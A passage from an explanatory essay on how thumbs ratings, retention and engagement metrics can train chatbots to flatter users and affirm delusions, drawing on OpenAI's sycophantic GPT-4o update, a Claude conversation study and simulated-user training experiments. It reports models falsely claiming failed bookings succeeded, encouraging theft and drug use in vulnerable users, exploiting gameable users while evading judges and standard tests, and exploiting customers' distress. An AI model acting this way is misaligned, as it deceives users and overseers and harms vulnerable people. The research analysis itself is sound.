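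OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. A new reward can have this effect even if nobody reduces the weight on the old one. Suppose the primary signal scores an honest answer two points above a flattering one, while the thumbs signal scores the flattering one three points higher. If the developer adds the thumbs signal at half weight, the honest answer's lead shrinks from two points to half a point, and at full weight the flattering answer wins by one. These numbers are illustrative, since OpenAI's account includes no weights.

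The update passed most of its checks before launch. It generally did well on OpenAI's prepared test questions, and the small number of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Four OpenAI employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries of The New York Times that users preferred this version's answers and were more likely to return to it daily.

OpenAI says some of its expert testers sensed that the model's behaviour was slightly off, though its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy. But employees told the Times reporters that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had found the model too eager to validate users and keep them talking, and had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. By either account, the company had to weigh its testers' impressions against favourable numbers, without a pre-launch test that measured sycophancy. It relied on the numbers, a decision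 it later described as "the wrong call".

Users began to complain at once. One mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and the chatbot replied that it had potential. OpenAI later acknowledged that the update had not only flattered users but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday the company had decided the behaviour was unacceptable. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

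The quick reversal depended on complaints from people who recognised the flattery and found it absurd. A user who believed he had solved the mysteries of the universe would have had no reason to complain when ChatGPT agreed. If an update made a chatbot more agreeable only towards users with delusions, the developer would probably receive far fewer complaints, and the ratings might improve.

It is harder to say how much of the sycophancy came from the thumbs data. OpenAI wrote that each of the combined changes "may have played a part" and that user feedback had likely amplified the shift. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that teams inside the company concluded more firmly that the training had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. Neither account compares the same model trained with and without the thumbs reward, so neither shows how much the reward contributed. Meta ran such a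 comparison with hearts, but it measured general helpfulness and safety, not whether the chatbot agreed more readily with false beliefs.

The version that OpenAI restored dated from late March. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, described the last couple of updates, including that one, as too sycophantic, so removing the April update did not remove the problem. Thumbs data may already have influenced earlier versions, since OpenAI's first statement on the affair describes such feedback as a regular part of shaping the model's behaviour, but the sycophancy may also have had other causes. The April episode is good evidence that approval can lead a developer to release a harmful model, but weaker evidence that thumbs ratings made the model harmful.

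### Ratings of potentially harmful Claude conversations

OpenAI's account covers the whole user base and does not show how people rated particular harmful answers. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to showing this, with data from Claude. The researchers first used language models to classify 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025, so that no researcher had to read a private conversation.

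The team looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs about reality, value judgements or actions. Value judgements were at risk when users let Claude decide what was right or wrong, and actions were at risk when users handed over personal decisions, for example by asking for a complete script for a break-up. The classifier rated each risk as none, mild, moderate or severe. For beliefs, "moderate" included cases where Claude validated a questionable belief or failed to challenge a misperception, and "severe" included cases where it confirmed a delusion.

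About one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%) had severe potential to distort the user's beliefs. In one group of these, Claude treated technical glitches and coincidences as proof of a conspiracy against the user, with words such as "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN", often over 30 to 50 exchanges or more, while the users kept asking questions such as "am I crazy?" In another group, Claude affirmed users' claims to be prophets, chosen ones or God. Across the moderate and severe cases, Claude seldom invented the false belief and usually validated something the user had proposed, and the user then built on that validation. Anthropic stresses in its summary of the study that users actively sought such answers and rarely pushed back.

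Sharma and colleagues also analysed a separate set of 563,612 interactions that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down between October 2024 and November 2025. Overall, 79.8% of the ratings were positive. The share was higher for conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort each of beliefs, value judgements and actions.

The researchers then looked for signs that a distortion had actually happened. Some users appeared to have adopted a false belief, saying things such as "you've opened my eyes", and these conversations also had above-average ratings. In the examples the team describes, people had ended relationships, sent confrontational messages or prepared public announcements because of such beliefs, and most still held the beliefs and expressed no regret. Other users had acted on Claude's advice in ways that seemed to conflict with their values, typically by sending a message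 it had drafted to a partner or relative. They often expressed regret, saying things such as "it wasn't me", and their ratings were well below average. Ratings were also low where users had adopted value judgements that did not seem to be their own.

This contrast is the closest thing to field evidence on how insight affects ratings. Both groups used the same chatbot and the same two buttons, and both had apparently come to harm. People who realised that something had gone wrong tended to rate the conversation negatively, while those who had unknowingly adopted a false belief tended to rate it positively. If the same holds in psychosis, developers will receive negative ratings for the harms that users recognise, but positive ratings for those they miss.

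However, part of the contrast comes from how the researchers identified the cases. They recognised distorted actions largely by expressions of regret, and a user who has just written "you made me do stupid things" is unlikely to press thumbs-up. They recognised false beliefs partly by expressions of agreement, and one example, "thank you for saving the day Claude", expresses approval much as a thumbs-up does. A user who adopted a false belief and later saw through it might not have appeared in that group. The result therefore shows that ratings follow what users think of an answer, but it does not give a reliable estimate of how much insight changes them.

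The study also has no diagnoses. Someone who accepts a conspiracy theory or misreads a partner's feelings has a false belief but usually no psychosis, and the most common subject of distorted beliefs was what other people were thinking or feeling. In psychiatry, insight concerns awareness of illness, but these conversations show at most whether someone noticed a mistake. The classifier, itself a Claude model, also made errors. Over 95% of its scores were within one level of a human's on a four-level scale, but a one-level error could mean rating a mild case as moderate, which was the threshold for the analysis of user ratings.

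The subject of the conversations is less likely to explain the high ratings. Much of Claude's use is for programming, where users can easily mark down an answer that fails, so personal conversations might get better ratings whatever Claude wrote. Sharma and colleagues considered this but found consistent patterns across all subjects.

A thumbs-up doesn't show how the same user would have rated a different answer. A man who gave a thumbs-up to an answer confirming his theory might also have given one to a friendly challenge. Experiments can compare the two kinds of answer, though with ordinary participants. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), people who got sycophantic answers rated their quality about 9% higher than people who got non-sycophantic ones. This held for both hypothetical situations and live conversations.

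In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 participants talked briefly with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, then picked the one they most wanted to continue with. They picked the sycophantic one 54.6% of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it were especially likely to say it had understood them best, but no more likely than the others to say it had given the most useful advice.

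These experiments make it more plausible that agreement itself caused some of the extra approval in the Claude data. They also make it less likely that healthy users' ratings will cancel out the mistaken ones, since healthy users lean towards agreement as well. But 45.4% of participants chose one of the other two chatbots, and those who chose the challenging one were more likely to say it gave objective advice. It is unknown whether people with delusions would divide the same way. They might value feeling understood even more, as the emails to OpenAI suggest, or some might welcome a calm reason to doubt a frightening belief.

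The Claude ratings also come from people who chose to give them. The share of rated interactions with moderate or severe potential for distortion rose during the period, with a sharp increase around June 2025. Sharma and colleagues could not determine why. They suggest one possible reason is that as models get better at basic tasks, fewer people send a thumbs-down about simple failures, so personal and emotional conversations make up more of the ratings. In that case, a developer's feedback could depend more on vulnerable users even if the same people use the chatbot.

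Such conversations may already be over-represented among rated interactions. Signs that a user had adopted a false belief appeared in about 1% of rated interactions in August 2025, compared with 0.048% of ordinary conversations in December 2025. The researchers warn against comparing the two rates directly, and the months differ, but a gap of about twentyfold suggests that the share of unreliable ratings could be well above what the prevalence of illness among users would imply.

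### What a standard preference model rewards

High ratings do harm only if they affect training, and developers rarely train on raw user ratings alone. Sharma and colleagues therefore tested whether a preference model of the kind Anthropic uses to train assistants would push a chatbot towards answers that distort users' beliefs, value judgements or actions. Anthropic had trained the model to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers.

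The researchers began with 3,600 invented conversations, each ending with a message that invited a bad answer, such as a request to confirm a suspicion or make a decision. A Claude model instructed to be as validating and directive as possible answered each one ten times. The researchers kept the 360 conversations that most often produced harmful answers. Some involved paranoia, grandiose delusions or a user in a mental health crisis, while others involved ordinary questions about work, parenting and relationships.

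Claude Sonnet 4.5, without those instructions, then wrote 32 answers to each of the 360 conversations, and another Claude model judged whether each answer supported a distortion. Using best-of-N sampling, the researchers took N of the answers to each conversation, kept the one that the preference model scored highest, and counted how often the kept answer was harmful. A larger N imitates stronger training because the preference model has more answers to choose from.

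For comparison, they included two artificial preference models, one that chose a harmless answer whenever there was one and another that chose a harmful answer whenever there was one. Suppose half of all answers are harmful and each model chooses from four answers (N = 4). The first model chooses a harmful answer only when all four are harmful, about 6% of the time, and the second chooses one about 94% of the time. A preference model whose scores were unrelated to harm would choose a harmful answer 50% of the time for any N.

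The standard preference model behaved much like that last case: the rate of harmful answers did not change substantially as N increased. This is better than the thumbs data suggested, perhaps because the model was also trained for honesty and harmlessness. But if a chatbot already tends to confirm delusions, optimising against a preference model that is neutral overall will not reliably stop it, and adding a thumbs reward could make confirmation more likely.

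The test is a weak guide to psychosis in particular, because many of the answers it counted as harmful were fairly mild. In one example, a user who has not eaten by early afternoon asks the chatbot to decide what to do next. Both answers recommend food, but the judge classed one as harmful because it gave orders and the other as harmless because it left the choice to the user. The preference model scored the commanding answer higher (0.84 against −0.14), and many people would prefer it too. This reveals little about how the same model would score an answer confirming a user's belief that the neighbours are spies. Sharma and colleagues also found that the judge sometimes classified answers differently for no apparent reason, and they caution that the true effect may be smaller than the one they measured.

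## How training finds a small group of unreliable raters

One objection is that people with psychosis or mania are too few to have much effect on how a chatbot behaves. OpenAI estimates that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users show possible signs of either condition. At that rate, a million raters would include about 700 such people. If all 700 approved of harmful answers, the other 999,300 raters would seem to outvote them easily.

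A small group of unreliable raters can affect how a chatbot answers people like them, even if most raters are reliable, because a language model's answer depends on the conversation so far. Training can make a model agree more readily with people who say that someone is following them, without changing its answers about tax. A preference model also scores each answer together with its conversation. Users who only ask for recipes never rate answers about a surveillance plot, so they have little effect on how those answers are scored. The scores depend mostly on the people who have such conversations, and on how many of them give unreliable approval.

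### A worked example

As an example with invented numbers, suppose 1,000 out of a million ratings come from conversations about a delusion, and users who lack insight give 700 of them. The other 300 come from people such as patients who have learned to recognise their symptoms and relatives asking about a strange message they received. Users who lack insight then give 0.07% of all ratings but 70% of the ratings in these conversations.

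Suppose also that the two groups approve of answers at these rates:

| Raters | Share of ratings | Approve of affirming answers | Approve of corrective answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lack insight | 70% | 90% | 30% |
| Others | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| All | 100% | 75% | 42% |

Average approval is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.75 for affirming answers and 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42 for corrective ones, so training on these ratings favours affirmation. People who preferred correction will also get affirming answers, including a patient who only wanted to check whether he was relapsing.

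Let *s* be the share of ratings from users who lack insight. Affirming answers average 0.9*s* + 0.4(1 − *s*), and corrective answers average 0.3*s* + 0.7(1 − *s*). These are equal when 0.9*s* = 0.3, so *s* is one third. Above that share, affirming answers have the higher average rating. This threshold does not depend on the total number of users.

The break-even share depends on how strongly each group prefers corrective or agreeing answers. If users who lack insight approved of 60% of corrective answers instead of 30%, perhaps because the chatbot corrected them gently, the break-even share would rise to one half. If the other users approved of only 50% of corrective answers instead of 70%, it would fall to one seventh. The second change is plausible, since ordinary participants in experiments also tend to prefer answers that agree with them. The real approval rates for conversations about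 delusions are unknown.

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) argues that stressful work could shift many paid raters' judgements in the same direction and shift a preference model similarly. It proposes tests of this idea but reports no experiment.

The example also assumes that training can distinguish conversations about delusions from others. Preference models can recognise the kind of conversation. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of chatbots in commercial use, reports that the ratio of positive to negative ratings differed greatly between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation. A preference model could therefore predict ratings by recognising the use, regardless of the answer's quality. If the training data included very few conversations about delusions, the model would rely more on similar conversations, such as ordinary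 emotional support. That would help only if users in those conversations rewarded honest answers.

### How far a difference in ratings moves a model

How much training changes a chatbot depends on more than the average rating of its answers. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) calculates this change for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) that rewards high scores and penalises drift from the starting model. In the ideal case, training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(β*r*), where *r* is the answer's reward and β is the strength of training, then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. For a given prompt, agreement with a false belief becomes more common if agreeing answers have a higher average value of e^(β*r*) than corrective ones.

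In the worked example, if every affirming answer earned 0.75 and every corrective answer 0.42, training would multiply the odds of affirmation by e^(0.33β). At a strength of β = 10, chosen for illustration, the factor is 27. A model that affirmed delusions 10% of the time would then affirm them 75% of the time, while one that started at 0.1% would reach only 2.6%. A model that almost never affirms delusions is therefore partly protected, because training has few affirming answers to strengthen.

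Repeated training can weaken this protection. If the developer started a second, identical round from the new model, the rate would rise from 2.6% to 42%. Companies that retrain on fresh feedback from each version could cause a similar build-up, although other rewards and safety training would limit it.

### Training on simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether training could find a small group of unreliable raters. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that already had safety training, on feedback from simulated users. After each conversation, another language model rated the chatbot's answers from 1 to 10 as the user would. They labelled the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations thumbs-up and the lowest-rated sixteenth thumbs-down, trained the chatbot on those,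 and repeated the process with the updated chatbot. They used Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO), a training method that can use single good or bad labels instead of comparisons between pairs of answers.

The experiment had four settings, with about 130,000 opening situations. In the first, users told a therapy chatbot about problems such as drinking, gambling or overspending, and rated it highly if it supported what they wanted to do. In the second, a chatbot tried to book tickets with a tool that always failed, but users could not see the failure and disliked hearing about errors. In the third, users asked whether to try something risky for the first time, and those who went ahead enjoyed it, which raised their later ratings. In the fourth, users asked political questions and preferred answers that matched their ideology.

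At first, all the simulated users were gameable, meaning that harmful answers could lead them to give positive feedback. Within a few rounds of training, harmful behaviour emerged or increased in every setting. The booking chatbot claimed that failed bookings had succeeded. When a pharmacist with a gambling problem told the therapy chatbot she was thinking of selling medicine from her pharmacy to buy lottery tickets, it called the plan clever and advised her to keep the inventory looking right so that nobody would notice.

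Not everyone who talks to a therapy chatbot wants encouragement to gamble, so the next experiment mixed gameable users with users who rated good advice highly. Before each therapy conversation, the chatbot received notes about the user. The notes described gameable users as gullible or heavily dependent on the chatbot, and the other users as independent. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while treating the others appropriately.

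Two conversations with a version trained with 10% gameable users show the difference. In both, a man who had been off methamphetamine for three days asked whether to take a little to get through his shifts. He was the same in both except for one trait in his notes. When he was recorded as treating the chatbot's words as absolute truth, it told him to take "a small hit". When he was recorded as open to other ways of managing stress, it praised him for staying clean and suggested exercise or meditation.

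Two percent was enough because the notes separated the two groups. Almost everyone whose notes described a dependent person was gameable, however rare such people were overall. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, a blog post about the paper, the researchers report that the harm to gameable users hardly changed as their share of users changed. They suggest that the number of examples matters more than the percentage, and point out that a language model can learn about Paris without Paris making up 5% of its training data.

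Further tests, with equal numbers of gameable and other users, showed that the chatbot could tell the two groups apart even when the notes did not mention gullibility. In one test, the only difference in the notes was that gameable users liked red and the others liked blue. The chatbot learned this pattern faster than it did when the notes described gullible people. Williams and colleagues suggest that describing someone as gullible, unlike mentioning a preference for red, may make a safety-trained model more careful, which slows the discovery that harmful answers earn high ratings.

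The test closest to the worked example gave both groups identical openings, so the chatbot could tell them apart only by their replies. After training, 75% of its conversations with gameable users were harmful, compared with 20% of its conversations with the others. The researchers expect these figures to depend on the share of gameable users, because that share determines which answer has the higher expected reward when the chatbot can't tell which type a user is.

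Real conversations about delusions probably fall between these cases. A man who writes that his neighbours have bugged his flat shows clearly that he may have a delusion, but less clearly whether he recognises it. Training could therefore distinguish him from people asking for recipes much more easily than from people who have the same fear but want a second opinion.

### Safety data and AI vetoes

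Williams and colleagues also tried two safeguards. They first mixed in examples from two public safety datasets, which made up as much as 75% of the training data. This reduced harmful behaviour only slightly. A likely reason is that the safety examples taught the model how to answer other kinds of prompts, while the simulated therapy users still rewarded encouragement in their own conversations.

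In the second safeguard, another language model, GPT-4o-mini, reviewed conversations before training and vetoed harmful ones. The researchers compared four versions:

- a simple question about whether the chatbot had behaved harmfully;
- the same kind of judgement, guided by a long list of principles;
- a harm score from 1 to 5, with a veto for anything above 2;
- the simple question again, but with vetoed answers used as bad examples instead of thrown away.

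Vetoes often reduced harm, but no version worked best in every setting. In the booking setting, they stopped the chatbot from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded. The chatbot instead learned to talk users out of booking, for example by asking whether they wanted to visit New York in such weather. This tactic also avoided mentioning the error, but would be harder for an outside reader to spot. The judge missed much of this, although its instructions said that users could not see errors and listed hiding them as an example of deception.

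In the therapy setting, the judge recognised most harmful answers, but the chatbot learned to produce them anyway. By the end of training, the judge was vetoing almost all of the chatbot's conversations. According to the blog post, the chatbot had learned from the mild answers that passed. Among those, slightly more encouraging answers earned higher ratings, and the chatbot extrapolated from that difference to extreme encouragement that had never been rewarded.

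Something similar could happen with delusions. A filter might remove every answer that says the neighbours are spies but keep answers such as "you're very observant" and "it makes sense that you noticed a pattern". If users rated these higher than answers that offered an ordinary explanation, training could still move the chatbot towards confirming the delusion. To prevent this, a developer would have to correct for users' preferences among the answers that pass the filter, as well as filtering out the unacceptable ones.

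Shapira and colleagues propose such a correction. They subtract a penalty from the reward for answers that agree with the user's false belief, and calculate the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing agreement. To apply it, a developer must know which beliefs are false. That is easy for a quiz question, but harder when a user says that his employer is watching him, because some employers do watch their employees.

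### Why standard tests missed the harm

Williams and colleagues also ran their trained models through public tests of sycophancy and toxicity. In one sycophancy test, the model answers quiz questions, sometimes with an added remark such as "I think the answer is" followed by a wrong answer. The test measures how much the remark changes the model's accuracy. In another, the model gives feedback on a poem, argument or solution that the user claims to like or dislike. The model completes unfinished sentences in the toxicity test.

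Test scores often changed little after training, even when every simulated user had been gameable. When 2% had been gameable in the therapy setting, the scores matched the original model's. The tests used quiz questions and unfinished sentences, which contained no notes about a dependent user and so did not trigger the harmful behaviour. Adding safety data improved the therapy model's test scores without making its answers to gameable users much less harmful, so a developer who relied on the scores would have concluded that the safeguard had worked.

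A test on ordinary conversations would also be poor at detecting harm to users with psychosis. OpenAI estimates that 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania, which is about one message in a random sample of 10,000. Even if an update made the chatbot affirm delusions every time, the overall rate of harmful answers would rise by at most about 0.01 percentage points. An A/B test that compared average satisfaction would be equally insensitive.

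Reading the model's reasoning might not have revealed the problem either. When the researchers had the therapy model write out its reasoning before answering, it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user. In one extreme test, the notes said that thousands of doctors were certain a man would die if he took methamphetamine. The model recommended the drug anyway, writing that the doctors were wrong.

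Targeted tests work better because they include the relevant conversations. OpenAI tested two versions of GPT-5 on more than 1,000 mental health conversations chosen for their difficulty. Its automated scoring found that the earlier version followed the company's guidelines in 27% of cases and the updated version in 92%. Because the conversations were unusually hard, 27% is not the earlier version's usual rate. Even so, a difference this large could easily go unnoticed in an average over all messages. The company has since added mental health emergencies such as psychosis and mania to its standard tests for new models.

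A targeted test can miss a cue that nobody thought to include. The model that encouraged people who liked red would pass any test that never mentioned a favourite colour. In the comments on the blog post, one of the researchers suggested rerunning standard tests with the notes about gameable users attached, and expected much worse scores. This works when the developer knows which notes matter. Any cue the model learned must appear in its training conversations, so a developer who doesn't know which notes matter can examine a sample of those conversations, paying particular attention to harmful answers that users liked.

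### Results with other models

Williams and colleagues also saw harmful behaviour increase in Google's Gemma 2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), compared with 8 billion in Llama-3-8B.

Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) trained 11 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, the most direct follow-up. They adapted the therapy, risky-advice and political settings, made half the users gameable, and measured how much more harmful the answers to gameable users became. Their training method compared five answers to the same message and strengthened the better-rated ones.

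Larger models exploited gameable users less in the therapy setting (the correlation between size and exploitation was −0.84), but more in the risky advice (0.81) and politics (0.72) settings. The difference between therapy and risky advice was surprising, because both involved users considering harmful behaviour. In the advice setting, a trained chatbot told one gameable user, an aspiring fashion model thinking of smoking to stay thin, "you'd be a fool not to try".

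The researchers then changed the advice setting step by step to resemble the therapy setting. Larger models became safer only after the researchers had described the chatbot as a therapist in the instructions, stated in the notes that the user was vulnerable, and removed the difference in writing style between the two groups. In the original advice setting, the only sign that a user was gameable was a message that seemed to seek approval. Larger models were apparently better both at responding carefully to an explicit warning and at exploiting a subtle cue.

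The second result is more worrying for psychosis. Few people tell a chatbot that they lack insight, and a general-purpose chatbot is not given the role of a therapist, which would make it more cautious. Signs of impaired insight are more likely to appear in what users believe and how they write. But the study tested only small models, so it is unclear whether much larger ones show the same pattern.

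The study also found that safety training offered some protection. Two models of about 7 billion parameters without safety training became as exploitative in the therapy setting as the smallest chat models, while safety-trained models of the same size showed little or no exploitation. Eshuijs and colleagues think this is because their method could strengthen only answers that a model already gave fairly often. Williams and colleagues used KTO with the highest-rated conversations from a large pool, so a rare harmful answer was more likely to enter the training data. This fits the calculation above, in which a model that rarely affirmed delusions changed less.

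The protection was hard to predict. Three of the safety-trained models initially answered gameable users no differently from other users, but one of them later became more exploitative than two smaller models. Most of the safety tests examined did not predict which models would become harmful. A sycophancy test was a strong predictor in the risky-advice setting but not in the therapy setting.

More recent models can also use signs of vulnerability, although this evidence comes from giving models instructions, not from training them on feedback. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, gave 15 models a hidden business goal, such as persuading an airline customer to accept a $150 voucher instead of a $420 refund. When the customer mentioned that money was tight, one model told them this was a reason to accept the voucher. Twelve of the 15 models used customers'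 distress or money troubles in this way. GPT-6.1-sol, one of the newest models in the study, pushed the hidden goal in at most 2.1% of its answers.

Jiang and colleagues' results show that many models can adapt harmful advice to a person's weakness, and that at least one usually does not when instructed to. A model that resists such an instruction may not resist training, because training, unlike an instruction, can gradually change the tendencies that made it resist.

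### From simulated users to people in psychosis

The experiments with simulated users show that training can find a small group of unreliable raters, but they are weaker evidence that people in psychosis or mania form such a group. A language model told to prefer encouragement will probably prefer it more consistently than a person would. Eshuijs and colleagues found that a second language model often gave quite different ratings when it played the same user. Real users might also leave, change their minds or be offended by flattery.

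Some evidence suggests that the effects of training on simulated people carry over to real ones. *Moloch's Bargain* (2025) reports that models trained to sell products to simulated customers also became better at persuading real people to buy. But buying a product is a much simpler reaction than approving of an answer about a delusion.

The gameable users in the therapy setting were meant to be gullible, so that they would believe what the chatbot told them. Psychosis is different, because a person with a delusion may hold on to it whatever the chatbot says. But the simulated users' ratings depended on whether the chatbot affirmed what they already wanted to do, and in this respect they resemble people who want a delusion confirmed. Some of the topics, including overspending and impulsive decisions, are also common problems in mania.

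The simulated conversations lasted only one or two turns. In an exploratory test with up to ten turns, training became unstable and did not increase harm further. Many of the conversations in which Claude confirmed users' conspiracy theories lasted 30 exchanges or more, so the experiments provide little evidence about how training affects a belief that grows over a long conversation.

The smallest group of gameable users made up 2% of the total, nearly 30 times OpenAI's 0.07%. If the number of examples matters more than the percentage, a popular chatbot may still collect enough examples. The roughly 560,000 weekly users with possible signs of psychosis or mania presumably each sent at least one message showing them. If users rated one message in a thousand, about the rate at which Meta's users sent hearts, those messages would receive at least 560 ratings a week, or about 29,000 a year. Eshuijs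 and colleagues changed their models' behaviour with about 300 messages from gameable users, each with five rated answers.

In those experiments, however, the simulated ratings were the only reward, and half of them came from gameable users. A commercial developer would mix a few hundred ratings a week with far more feedback from other users and with separate rewards for safety and accuracy. It might also use only a sample of the ratings, or discard conversations about mental health. It is unknown how many unreliable ratings it takes to change a chatbot under those conditions. A developer could test this by training two versions of a model, one with the ratings from conversations about delusions and one without, and comparing how they respond in such conversations.

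## Retention and heavy use as symptoms

A company can count how many people return to its chatbot the next day, how many messages they send and how long they stay. These measures cover all users, most of whom never press a thumbs-up button. Someone who keeps coming back for months has usually found the product useful, but a person with mania or psychosis may come back because they are ill.

### How illness changes use

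Mania reduces the need for sleep and increases talking and goal-directed activity, such as planning a business or trying to write a book in a week. Any of these changes can increase chatbot use. A man who sleeps three hours instead of eight is awake for five more hours a day. He can ask a chatbot about each new project at four in the morning, when his friends won't answer.

A delusion about a chatbot can make a person use it more. If a woman believes she has awakened a conscious being inside ChatGPT, she has a reason to visit it every day. A delusion can also leave a person with only the chatbot to confide in. Someone who thinks his family is part of a plot can't discuss the plot with them, and he may start to avoid friends who argue with him.

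A user who recovers from mania may sleep through the night, go back to work, lose interest in the invention he was discussing with the chatbot and stop using it. In the usage figures, he looks the same as someone who left because the answers were poor. An update that helped manic users to sleep and see a doctor could therefore do worse in an A/B test of daily return than a version that kept them talking all night.

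Illness can also reduce use. A user who suspects that the chatbot reports to the police may delete it. Withdrawal and loss of motivation, which are common in schizophrenia, can make a person do less of everything, and a manic user may stop abruptly because he is in hospital. A fall in use could therefore mean that someone is recovering or getting worse. These are expectations based on symptoms, not measurements of chatbot use.

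### Chat logs from delusional spirals

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* illustrates how heavy use can become. Jared Moore and colleagues collected the logs of 19 people who said chatbots had harmed them psychologically, or whose relatives said so. Many belonged to a support group for such users, and some had appeared in news stories. The team left out logs with no sign of delusions. The remaining logs contained 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, mostly with GPT-4o. The median conversation had 14 messages, but the longest had 5,067.

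Eleven of the logs included dates and covered between one and three years. On average, these users and their chatbots exchanged about 61 messages a day, and the heaviest user's log averaged 208. Because these averages include quieter periods, use at the height of a delusion was probably heavier.

The researchers drew up 28 codes for things that a user or chatbot might do in a message, such as endorsing a delusion or expressing romantic interest. A language model read each message along with the three before it and scored how well each code fitted, from 0 to 10. For most codes, the team counted the code as present if it scored 7 or more. On a test set of 560 messages, the model's decisions matched the majority view of three human raters 78% of the time.

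To find which codes went with longer conversations, the team then predicted how many more messages would follow each message, allowing for its position in the conversation. After either side expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was, on average, more than twice as long as after other messages. Conversations also ran longer after the chatbot implied that it was sentient, overstated its abilities or told users that their ideas had grand significance.

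A chatbot's affection or flattery may keep people talking, but people already deeply attached to a chatbot would also talk longer and express more affection. Moore and colleagues accept that heavy use could lead to these topics as well as result from them. The finding about overstated abilities is especially uncertain because the language model and the human raters hardly agreed on which messages overstated abilities (0.08, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The study also had no comparison group of heavy users without delusions, so the same patterns might appear in any long, personal conversation.

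### Counting people and counting messages

These users have more effect on metrics that count messages than on those that count people. Retention and daily active users count each person at most once in a period, so someone who writes all night counts the same as someone who asks one question. Total messages and average messages per user have no such limit, so heavy users can raise them a great deal.

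About 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or one in 1,400, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. If these users send 20 times the average number of messages, they write 1.4% of all messages, or about one in 70.

The multiple of 20 is invented and may be too high. UNU's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, a United Nations University summary of research by OpenAI and two universities, reports about 2.5 billion messages a day from over 700 million weekly users in mid-2025, or about 3.6 a day for each weekly user. Users wrote a little under half of the messages in the delusional chat logs, so those with dated logs sent about 28 a day on average, eight times the average for all weekly users. The heaviest sent 27 times that average. If the 0.07% of users sent eight times the average, they would write about 0.6% of all messages. The true share could be lower, because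 people who donate thousands of messages to a study of harm are probably heavier users than most people with symptoms.

OpenAI's estimate that 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania is consistent with the 1.4% because it leaves out everything else the same people write, such as a manic user's request for a logo for his new company. If these users write 1.4% of all messages, about one in 140 of their messages shows such signs.

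In the delusional chat logs, 15.5% of users' messages showed delusional thinking, a much higher rate than OpenAI's. But the researchers had selected logs with delusions, and they counted any apparent belief in something impossible or highly implausible, whereas OpenAI looked for possible emergencies. Comparing the two rates is therefore of little use for estimating how many messages people in psychosis or mania send.

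The choice of measure also affects training. With the invented numbers, a developer who picks messages at random gives these users 20 times the weight they would get from picking users at random and taking one message from each. If an update made these users write twice as much, total messages would rise by 1.4%, which could look like a modest success. Retention would rise by only 0.07 percentage points even if every one of them went from never returning to always returning.

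### Return rates in OpenAI's decisions

Users in psychosis or mania are probably too few to decide which version of a chatbot wins a retention test. The greater danger is that most people return more often to an agreeable version, so the company releases it to everyone, including the people it harms.

In early 2023, OpenAI hired an audience-measurement firm to track how often people used ChatGPT each hour, day, week and month, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for The New York Times. Nick Turley, now the head of ChatGPT, told them that this was controversial because the company had until then cared mainly about whether its research demonstrations impressed people. By April 2025, they report, the rate at which people returned daily or weekly had become an important measure of success.

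For that month's update to GPT-4o, engineers created many candidate versions, picked the handful that scored best on intelligence and safety, and A/B tested them on some users. A version that employees called HH stood out, and its daily return rate counted in its favour. HH was the sycophantic update that OpenAI began withdrawing within days of its release.

OpenAI spokesperson Hannah Wong responded to the investigation by saying that the company aims for "healthy engagement" and repeating its view that return visits are a sign of usefulness. A few months earlier, OpenAI had written that "less time in the product" is often a sign that it worked, and had introduced break reminders for long sessions. Not rewarding time spent removes one reason to keep a manic user talking through the night. But if versions are judged by daily return, one that brings him back the next night still scores better.

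In August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5, which was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking. Some users found it cold. That October, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, Turley declared a "Code Orange" and told employees that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo with a goal of increasing daily active users by 5% before the end of the year. To meet that goal, the company would have to attract millions more daily users, mostly healthy people, many of whom like a chatbot to agree with them.

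Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025) report in *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* that Altman told employees in December to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals", which include one-click ratings. A person who had worked on GPT-4o told the reporters that relying on such signals had produced a "wow" bump in daily active users. Altman thought the company had since dealt with the worst side effects. The bump suggests that ratings and retention are poor checks on each other, because training on one can raise both.

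In a later interview for BG2Pod's *ChatGPT* (2026), the host asked Turley to divide 100 points among the company's metrics, and he gave them all to long-term retention. He argued that if enough people come back in three months, the product must be solving their problems. A three-month measure excludes people who use a chatbot heavily during a few weeks of mania and then leave. It is less reliable at excluding people with psychosis, which can go untreated for longer than three months, as it did for some patients in the Barcelona study.

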